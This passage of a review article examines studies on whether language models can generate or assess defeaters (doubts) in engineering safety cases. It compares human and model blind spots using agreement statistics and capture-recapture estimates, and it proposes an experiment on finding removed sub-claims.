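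Human reviewers are also an inconsistent standard. *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) reanalysed two experts' ratings of generated defeaters, or doubts about a safety case. For cruise control, the experts gave the same rating to the explanation of why a doubt mattered in 42 of 75 cases (56%), when chance alone would give about 57%. They agreed more on where the problem lay (kappa of 0.442). The researchers then trained a program on the defeaters the experts agreed about. It can rate new defeaters more consistently, but its ratings reflect the experts' opinions and don't show whether a doubt is correct.

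Graydon and Lehman (2025), both at NASA, reviewed 14 works in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* and concluded that none had shown that these uses work. Many tests used published examples older than the models, so a model might have been repeating its training data. The examples were also much smaller than real safety cases. Graydon and Lehman suggest comparing the models with simpler aids, such as a checklist of common defeaters, as well as with unaided people.

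Models have improved since those tests. When Tetteh and colleagues applied their tool to its own design, a newer pair of models recovered 26 of its 29 safety principles and a weaker pair recovered 15. The GPT-3.5 hit rates are probably too low for current models. Graydon and Lehman's objection about published examples still applies, and it may be stronger for newer models because the examples are more likely to be in their training data.

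Models can review a finished case too. In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu and colleagues turned standard review criteria into logical rules and had four models apply them. The better models gave useful reviews, but some comments were invented or too general to act on. Yu and colleagues still want people to refine the results.

### Do models and people miss the same things?

A model that misses many hazards can still help if it finds ones its users miss. In Viger's user study, about 23% of the defeaters were found only by people and about 30% only by the model. If these figures are shares of one combined list, people and the model both found the remaining 47%, so the model found about two-thirds of what the people found. The capture–recapture formula gives a total number of defeaters about 15% larger than the combined list, but this is probably too low if people and models share blind spots.

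AI models and engineers could miss the same hazards because models learn from what people have written. Neither is likely to name a hazard that no accident report or textbook has described. However, a tired engineer may forget a well-known hazard that a model would list at once. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) argues that when AI acts as an adviser, its errors are "largely uncorrelated" with lapses of human attention. This is plausible for forgotten hazards, but lapses of attention are only one reason for a gap in a safety case.

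Two models are likely to be more alike than a model and a person. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites a comparison of doctors and language models on 2,133 medical cases, in which models' errors differed more from doctors' errors than from those of other models. Bloomfield asked ChatGPT and Gemini to list defeaters to the same project report. The lists contained about 40 defeaters, and a capture–recapture estimate gave a total of about 70. Bloomfield calls the estimate "not meaningful", partly because the two models share training data. Both models also missed the defeater Bloomfield considered most important, though they found its general class.

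Even when people and models make different mistakes, combining their judgements can be difficult. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on safety-related tasks that AI models also attempted. They found that people and models could each correct many of the other's errors. But people with AI assistance corrected the AI's errors less often, even where their overall accuracy rose. On average, the methods the researchers tried for combining the two sets of judgements improved little on the better set alone.

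For a safety case, this is a reason for engineers to write their own list before they see the model's. Practitioners in Viger's study found the generated defeaters especially useful as a check after a first pass. This order also keeps the two lists separate, which makes it possible to measure how much they overlap.

None of these studies measured whether engineers and models miss the same sub-claims in a decomposition whose gaps were already known. Researchers could test this by removing sub-claims from unpublished safety cases and asking engineers and a model to find what is missing. Suppose that, out of 40 removed sub-claims, the engineers miss 12 and the model misses 10. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss about three, so adding the model's review would cut the undetected gaps from 12 to about three. If nine of the sub-claims they miss are the same, it would cut the gaps only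 to nine.
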